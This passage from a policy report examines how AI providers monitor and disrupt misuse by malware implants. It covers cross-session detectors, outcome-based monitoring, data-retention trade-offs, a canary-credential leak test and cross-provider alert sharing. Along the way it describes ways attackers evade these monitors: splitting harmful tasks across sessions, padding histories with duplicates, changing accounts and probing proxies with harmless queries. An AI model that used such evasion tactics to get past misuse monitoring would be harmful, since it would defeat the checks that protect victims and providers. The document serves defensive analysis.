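The second signal is absent from 570 of the 950 malware-serving accounts that the first detector caught, so the provider can't suspend those 570 on this evidence. The provider can still keep their records for longer and wait for a report, which is a good reason to have more than one level of response.

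All these figures depend on the number of attackers, which no provider knows. With 100 accounts serving malware instead of 1,000, flags based on the same two independent signals would be correct about 66% of the time. A provider should estimate its error rate by reviewing a random sample of flagged accounts rather than relying on a calculation like this one.

### Detecting misuse across sessions and accounts

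An attacker can spread work over many conversations so that each one looks harmless. Researchers have tried to detect this by examining each user's whole history. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 queries. Its detector scored every query, kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones, and gave these together to a language model that judged the user.

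The researchers measured the results by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for whole users. A smaller model they had trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Simulated attackers who added large numbers of harmless queries could still increase false alarms for every detector in the study.

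Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, first measured how much spreading a harmful task across sessions matters. They gave nine models two harmful tasks in 1,080 runs. On average, the attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when one prompt contained the whole task and 37.4% when separate sessions each handled a part. Splitting the work made no meaningful difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

Their detector, also called Magnet, examines what the model produced for users rather than what users say they want. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires, such as a fake login page for phishing. A language model checks each session's output for these components, and the system adds any it finds to the user's record. Repeated or harmless sessions don't change the record. Once the record contains a set share of an attack's components, the system flags the user.

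Isak and Dressman compared the precision (the share of flags that were correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught) of Magnet and two other detectors on 336 scenarios. Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and its published overall score.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Judges the user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% |
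| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% |

Looking across sessions clearly helps, but Magnet is only slightly better than the simpler method of keeping 20 messages. Its advantage is bigger when an attacker floods the history with copies of one session. At 25 copies, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the 20-message method's fell from 59% to 43% because the duplicates pushed out other evidence.

Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately balanced attacks and harmless cases. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's results imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.6%. Among the 10 million accounts in the earlier example, it would flag 750 of the accounts that serve malware and roughly 350,000 innocent ones. That false-alarm rate may be too high, since the harmless cases included failed attacks as well as ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and ordinary users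 might trigger fewer alarms. Even a rate ten times lower would leave 35,000 innocent accounts flagged.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a user's history for queries that share a goal, even if their wording differs, and classifying them together. The paper notes that this would reduce users' privacy, because the provider would have to keep and search sensitive histories. The search would miss an attacker who split the work among accounts or providers. The researchers could not estimate how common such attacks are because they had no access to companies' logs.

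These methods suit an attacker who builds tools with a model over days or weeks, but they work poorly for implants. A storage relay sends the model no prompts, and a decision source may send the same short prompt thousands of times without accumulating anything. The useful pattern for an implant is the same program appearing on many victims' machines.

Both kinds of attacker can also change accounts. Isak and Dressman tested only users who kept one account, and they suggest that future systems group activity by payment method, device, login token or network address. A provider would follow the same links from a reported key. Starting from a confirmed malware sample makes the search much safer, because the provider examines a few connected accounts instead of judging all 10 million.

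### Measuring whether it works

A count of suspended accounts would reward a provider for suspending more people. Four other measures come closer to what victims and customers care about:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to disruption | From the implant's first request to the moment it loses the channel | The attacker may already have another channel; the figures look better if they leave out open cases |
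| Victims per incident | Organisations with infected machines, with a separate count of those infected after the provider received evidence | A provider that searches harder finds more victims |
| Wrongful suspensions | The share of suspensions that an independent review finds mistaken | Appeals alone miss customers who simply leave |
| Recurrence | The share of attackers who return to the service within, say, 90 days | A low figure may mean that the provider failed to recognise them |

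Time to disruption includes the period before anyone complains, which the response times in most transparency reports leave out. The provider may be unable to shorten that period alone, but it should still know how long it lasts.

The separate count of late victims is probably the best test of the provider's own work. It excludes victims infected before any evidence existed, for whom nobody can blame an abuse desk. If ten more organisations lose data while a report waits in a queue, the provider is responsible for the delay.

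Improving one measure can also worsen another. A provider could reduce its time to disruption by suspending accounts on a single signal, but wrongful suspensions would rise sharply. In the worked example, suspending only accounts that show both signals would still cut off about 20 innocent customers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly they can get their accounts back.

A provider could test the system on past cases before letting it affect anyone. For accounts disabled after outside reports, the provider would check the signals against records from the preceding weeks to see how much earlier they would have raised an alarm. It would also check them against a random sample of ordinary accounts to count false alarms. The past cases would over-represent the kinds of attack that outsiders had already found, so good results would not show that the system could recognise new kinds.

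### Evidence that arrives after the harm

The main weakness of monitoring by outcome is that someone has to be harmed first, as SesameOp's victim was for months. The campaign whose targets included the Mexican water utility ran from December 2025 to February 2026, and the security company Gambit Security published its findings in April. Evidence that arrives two months after an attack ends may help identify the attacker, but it is too late to disrupt the attack.

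The method's effect depends on how long a campaign lasts and how much the attacker reuses across victims. Suppose an attacker infects one organisation a week for 20 weeks, and the first victim finds and reports the malware after eight weeks. If every implant carries the same key, disabling it then can protect the last 12 organisations and may cut the attacker off from the first eight. If each implant carries its own key, the provider learns of only one account from the report and has to find the others by looking for similar ones.

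Providers can gain time by using the first case to search for others. Once an investigator has confirmed a sample, the provider knows how often the program makes contact and what its requests look like. It can then search other accounts for the same pattern, much as Fuller and colleagues used one sample's decoding steps to find more dead drops. Some victims found this way will not yet know they have a problem. Planted keys are faster still because a thief may try one within seconds. They also work without any real customer having to lose anything.

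Outcome-based monitoring is not enough where a single incident would be intolerable. If a request would help someone shut down a hospital or a power network, the provider has to refuse it before there is any outcome to observe. Content-based monitoring is still necessary for such requests, despite its mistakes. Outcome-based monitoring is better suited to ordinary-looking requests, where a stricter content filter would mostly block administrators and security staff.

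Outside evidence also comes disproportionately from organisations that can afford to investigate. A bank with a security team will find the implant and extract the key, while a dental clinic may never learn that it was infected. If providers acted only on reports, attackers who targeted organisations with little money would be able to operate for longer. Providers should therefore also accept evidence from national response teams and non-profit groups that investigate for such victims.

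### Zero data retention

Many businesses do not want an AI company to keep their prompts. Under zero data retention, the provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* explains that the existing safety checks for these customers assess each interaction separately, and that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

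AI companies have disagreed about retaining customer data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required 30 days' retention from business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, in which an automated system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity. The data stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with a key the customer controls.

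Anthropic then took a similar approach. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Anthropic said it would offer eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November.

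The disagreement is now mostly about who holds the evidence. An analyst quoted in a Chinese report on OpenAI's system, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. He adds that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

Alerting the customer directly suits cases where a key has been stolen. Anthropic says the theft of business customers' credentials is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), Anthropic's system sends its alerts straight to the customer, without needing an Anthropic employee to review them. The key's owner has a strong reason to investigate and knows best which requests were genuine.

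This approach works much less well when the customer is dishonest, because an attacker who passed the provider's checks would receive the warning and control the evidence. Providers reduce this risk by limiting zero data retention to approved customers, but a criminal can take over an approved account or hide behind an approved reseller.

OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. It may then retain and review content that its classifiers flag. It promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which protects honest businesses from secret surveillance but also gives an attacker time to leave.

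Outcome-based monitoring depends less on stored content than these systems do. If a victim reports a key, the provider can disable it without having stored any prompts. To find other victims, the provider mainly needs the time, size and network address of each request. A malware sample may even contain the prompts, as PROMPTFLUX did. But NIK C2's operator types prompts during the attack, so under zero data retention they would probably be lost unless the victim's network had recorded them.

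A storage relay raises a different problem, because the customer has asked the service to store the messages. A promise not to retain prompts doesn't settle what the provider may do with files it stores for a customer.

### Private inference

Private inference goes further by preventing the provider's own staff from reading a prompt while the model processes it. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how it works:

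1. The provider runs the model on hardware with a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read.
2. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies exactly which code is running there.
3. The customer's software checks the certificate against a published fingerprint of the code.
4. The prompt travels to the protected area in encrypted form, and only the code inside can decrypt it.

OpenAI began testing private inference with a small group of customers in November 2026. If the technique spreads, providers will be unable to read past conversations even when they have good reason to. They could still run a misuse classifier inside the protected area and release only its result. Customers could use a certificate to check that the code did nothing else.

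With private inference, the provider would presumably still know which account to charge and when each request arrived, so it could act on a reported key. It could also count requests and compare their timing with a malware sample's activity. Private inference would therefore weaken content-based monitoring far more than monitoring by outcome.

The protection depends on correct use. Miller describes a theft of prompts from Phala, a company that sells private inference, in which the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker exploited a flaw in the software inside the protected area at NEAR AI, another such company. A valid certificate shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe.

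### The Dragos test and the danger of stored prompts

Attackers can steal the prompts that a provider keeps to catch them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) tested how well AI services protect prompts. Between July and November 2026, he and his colleagues at Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used services. Each prompt contained web links and fake credentials, including keys to empty Amazon accounts. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it showed that someone had read that prompt.

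In the test, Moore's team judged the providers by outcome. It had no access to their internal systems and needed none, because the stolen credentials revealed the leak.

Attackers had been stealing data from three providers, and none of them knew until researchers told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention setting. The same systems were processing real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

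In the largest breach, the attackers took every request the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 Amazon keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, which indicates that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived. Deleting the logs would not have stopped that theft, and Moore notes that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

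Other leaks make a stronger case for storing less. On a marketplace where sellers compete to run models at the lowest price, some sellers were logging customers' prompts and could read them without breaking into anything. One of these sellers, using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on the researchers' test servers.

In another case, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the researchers sent it in a prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

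Security monitoring can break a promise of privacy. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the AI company MiniMax admitted its monitoring system had extracted web links from customers' requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests had the zero-data-retention setting. MiniMax deleted the links and disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed. It said it had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders.

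OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies that run models, removed three providers after receiving the findings. It also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, the access points that providers offer for particular models. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers had flagged some of these endpoints and that OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

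A provider that monitors by outcome can preserve content only for accounts that outside evidence has already linked to an attack, and remove passwords and keys before storing it. This would sometimes leave investigators without a conversation they wanted to read. But prompts often contain working credentials, and anyone who stole a large store of prompts could use those credentials in further attacks.

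Providers can also use the researchers' method. OpenRouter says it is adapting the test to check providers continuously. An AI company could plant fake keys in its own logs and treat the first attempt to use one as evidence of a breach.

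## When one attacker uses several providers

Disabling one key may have no effect on an implant that can call models from several companies. CLOSEDQUORUM, for example, can call DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in China, Mistral in France and Google's Gemini in the United States. For the providers to stop it, all four would have to act, though they compete with one another and answer to different governments.

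### What an alert would add

Suppose each of the four providers independently has a 90% chance of cutting the attacker off. All four succeed about 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>), and in the remaining cases the attacker keeps at least one model. Now suppose the first provider to detect the attacker alerts the others, and each can then find and close the attacker's account with it. The attacker escapes only if all four providers miss it, which happens in one in 10,000 cases (0.1<sup>4</sup>), so the success rate rises to 99.99%.

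That figure depends above all on whether the other companies can recognise the attacker. The same person may use a different name, payment card and network address with each company, and a description of one account won't necessarily lead to the rest. The 90% is also generous, since no provider has shown that it catches nine in ten malicious accounts. The table adds a lower detection rate and an alert that works only half the time:

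| Each provider's own chance of detection | All four succeed without alerts | An alert leads each company to a missed account half the time | An alert always does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 81% | 99.99% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 16% | 76% |

Suppose each provider has a chance *d* of detecting the attacker on its own, and a chance *r* of finding an account it had missed after receiving an alert. All four then succeed with probability (*d* + (1 − *d*)*r*)<sup>4</sup> − ((1 − *d*)*r*)<sup>4</sup>. The subtraction removes the cases where no provider detects the attacker, so none sends an alert.

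Real providers are unlikely to be fully independent, because they use similar methods and may all miss the same ordinary-looking requests. In the extreme case, they always succeed or fail together. All four would then cut the attacker off 90% of the time without sharing alerts, and sharing them would add nothing.

Sharing alerts also spreads mistakes. Suppose an honest business uses all four services and has a 1% chance of being wrongly suspended from each. If the companies act independently, the chance that the business loses all four is one in 100 million. If each company automatically copies the others' suspensions, that chance rises to about 4%. A company that receives an alert should therefore check its own records before it suspends anyone.

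A malware sample makes it much easier to link an attacker's accounts across providers. A working copy of CLOSEDQUORUM would need a key for every service it uses, so one sample could identify accounts at all four companies, even if the attacker opened them under different names. A provider that only notices odd behaviour in its own logs learns nothing about accounts elsewhere. Another victim's copy might carry different keys, though.

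### What companies could share

| Item | What another provider could do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Malware sample, or its hash (a short fingerprint of the file) | Extract keys and request patterns from the sample; use the hash to find the same file in a malware database | Rebuilding the file changes the hash |
| Exposed key | Disable it, if the provider issued it | The key may belong to a victim |
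| Payment details | Look for other accounts that use the same card | The card may be stolen |
| Network addresses | Search its records for requests from the same place | Thousands of people may share an office or VPN address |
| Description of behaviour | Search for the same timing or fixed wording in prompts | Legitimate software may behave in a similar way |

Anyone who holds a working key can use it, so the finder should send the key only to the company that issued it. If the finder doesn't know which company that is, it can circulate a hash of the key for each company to compare with hashes of its own keys. Hashing protects keys because they are long and random, but it gives little protection to a card number or network address, which a computer can find by trying every possibility.

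Hashing prompts finds only exact copies. An implant that describes each infected machine in its prompt sends slightly different text every time, so companies would have to hash the part that stays the same.

Abuse teams also need to know that they are looking at the same malware. Talos's free toolkit, CAIRN, checks malware for traces of AI use and gives each sample an identifier for comparison. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that Fetterman, who led CAIRN's development, had found only about nine named families of AI-enabled malware, some of them research demonstrations, and that CAIRN has since detected about 20 more examples. With so few cases, a few people at each company could handle the alerts.

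### What the law allows

The main American protection for this kind of sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), it lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats with one another and with the government, and shields them from antitrust and some other liability when they do. Companies must first remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat, so a company could probably share an attacker's network address but would have to leave out irrelevant details about the owner of a stolen key.

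The act does not specifically address AI. That matters less for implants than for other AI risks, because a key or an address found in a password-stealing program is an ordinary sign of a cyberattack, whichever service the program contacts.

The act may expire, however. It lapsed briefly during the October 2025 government shutdown, though Computer Weekly reports that this appears to have had little effect on sharing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November that a stopgap measure kept the act's protections in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035.

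AI companies say competition law discourages them from working together. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that staff at leading developers often cite their lawyers' caution, and that in late 2024 US regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It quotes congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the industry non-profit Frontier Model Forum. He said members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

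A bipartisan bill from July 2026, which the article's authors helped to develop, would protect cooperation on AI security risks, including the use of AI for offensive cyber weapons. The politically disputed part would also let companies coordinate delays in releasing models. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that want exemptions so they can agree to limit development. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already gives companies more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. Companies should not need a new exemption to tell a competitor that its key is inside a piece of malware, since doing so has little in common with agreeing to slow development.

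In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law, also requires member states to let organisations share threat information voluntarily. Sending personal data to a company in China requires extra safeguards, because the EU has not recognised Chinese data protection as adequate. Sharing the hash of a malware file normally doesn't raise this problem.

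Trade secrecy mostly limits how much a company explains. A provider can report a malicious key without revealing how its classifiers work, but fully describing its detection rules would help both rivals and attackers.

### What existing bodies have done

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to a channel between AI providers. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may exchange information about model vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use that information only for safety and security.

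The agreement defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. An attacker with a stolen key fits that definition, but one who pays for an account and asks ordinary questions fits it only loosely.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). It doesn't give the number of alerts they sent or accounts they closed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement has ever helped cut off an implant.

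Of the four companies whose models CLOSEDQUORUM can query, only Google belongs to the Forum, so an alert sent to members would not reach DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. The Forum plans to include other frontier AI companies, and Mistral could plausibly join, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are much less likely to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three American companies share information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models.

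Other industries use information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect threat reports from their members and pass on warnings. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced plans for one devoted to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that officials were still circulating a draft memo and had no timeline. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that a new centre is unnecessary because existing ones already share intelligence about AI threats. IT-ISAC is defending its own role, but its argument is reasonable for implants, since most of what providers need to share about them is ordinary malware evidence. An existing centre would still need AI companies' abuse teams to take part.

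Direct competitors can set up such a centre. AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and five other American telecommunications companies did so in 2026 to cover blind spots in their individual defences, according to ExecutiveBiz (2026).

Government efforts have mostly focused on other problems. A playbook from CISA (2025) sets out voluntary ways for companies, American agencies and international partners to share information about AI security. The American government also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends indicators of an attack directly between computer systems. It could carry an alert about an implant, though the Congressional Research Service says the programme mainly distributes indicators from government agencies.

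In July 2026 the White House formed a group of AI developers and essential services, but its purpose is to share software vulnerabilities that AI systems find (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that CISA was missing from public discussions of the administration's AI task force, which experts thought could hamper its work with infrastructure operators.

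In August, more than 120 technology organisations backed a newer proposal with a broader membership. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes it as a confidential exchange for information about AI security incidents and near misses. It would cover open and proprietary systems, notify affected organisations and prevent any single vendor from controlling its findings. But it is designed mainly for learning from incidents, which is slower than closing an attacker's accounts.

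The best model for a fast response is the action against Glassworm, in which CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation disrupted four control channels at once. No group of AI companies appears to have done this yet to an implant that uses their models, but they could do it without a permanent organisation. A security company that found a working CLOSEDQUORUM sample could send each of the four providers the key that provider had issued and propose a time for all of them to disable their keys. DeepSeek and Google could both take part without sharing anything with each other.

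### Resellers, small hosts and exposed servers

Resellers can make coordination easier or harder. If an implant reaches all four models through one reseller, that reseller can end the implant's access to all of them by closing a single account. But if the reseller ignores reports, all four providers would have to cut off the reseller, which would also cut off its honest customers. Some resellers also switch automatically to another provider when one fails, so a request that one provider blocks may be sent to another.

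Arrangements for sharing alerts can easily leave out small hosts. Just Security notes that the Forum has no startups or smaller companies among its members, and that startups have fewer resources for legal review. An attacker who wants an ordinary open-weight model can choose among many small hosts. These hosts need a way to receive alerts without paying for membership or sharing their confidential information.

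Attackers can also use exposed servers, whose owners may not know that they are providing a service. Arghire's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* describes a campaign that the security company GreyNoise recorded on its decoy servers from 28 December 2025. Over 11 days, two network addresses produced 80,469 attack sessions in search of misconfigured proxies that would give access to commercial models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba. The attackers tested the servers with deliberately harmless questions, probably to avoid setting off alarms.

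Because GreyNoise counted visits to decoys, its figures don't show how many real proxies the attackers found. But a single leaking proxy could give an attacker access to several companies' models, and each company would see requests from a legitimate customer's server. In this case, sharing the two addresses could have helped every provider on the list. If the exposed server runs an open-weight model itself, no AI company sees the requests, and only the server's owner or its hosting company can close it.

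When attackers run a model on their own machine, even that possibility disappears.

### Whether substitution defeats the case for duties

A duty on one provider may achieve little if an attacker can replace any provider. An implant like CLOSEDQUORUM is cut off only if all four companies act. If each company succeeds 90% of the time, three of them all succeed in 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%, of cases, so the fourth usually determines whether the implant is cut off. At a 30% success rate, three all succeed in less than 3% of cases, so the fourth company's effort almost never makes a difference. This objection is therefore strong against a rule that binds only one or two large companies, but much weaker against one that covers most hosts and gets them to share alerts.

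Open-weight models are a harder problem because rules for hosts don't apply to an attacker who runs one privately. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. For many implants, that gap hardly matters. LAMEHUG worked in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model far weaker than today's best, and CLOSEDQUORUM only needs a model to choose from a short menu, which is easier than writing commands. Keeping the strongest models away from attackers may delay sophisticated attacks by some months, but it won't prevent simple ones.

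Making attackers switch can still be worthwhile because it raises their costs. As an invented example, suppose a private server with a suitable model costs $1,500 a month to rent and maintain, and an attacker makes $100 a month from each infected machine. An attacker with 200 machines earns $20,000 a month and can easily pay for the server, but one with ten machines earns $1,000 and would lose money. A smaller model would be cheaper to run. Still, higher costs discourage small criminals far more than large gangs, and they barely affect a state espionage group.

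When an attacker can switch providers, a duty to refuse requests loses more of its usefulness than the duties to disable a reported key and warn the victim. Disabling the key and warning the victim still help even if the attacker returns with a different model the next day, because the victim can clean the infected machine in the meantime.
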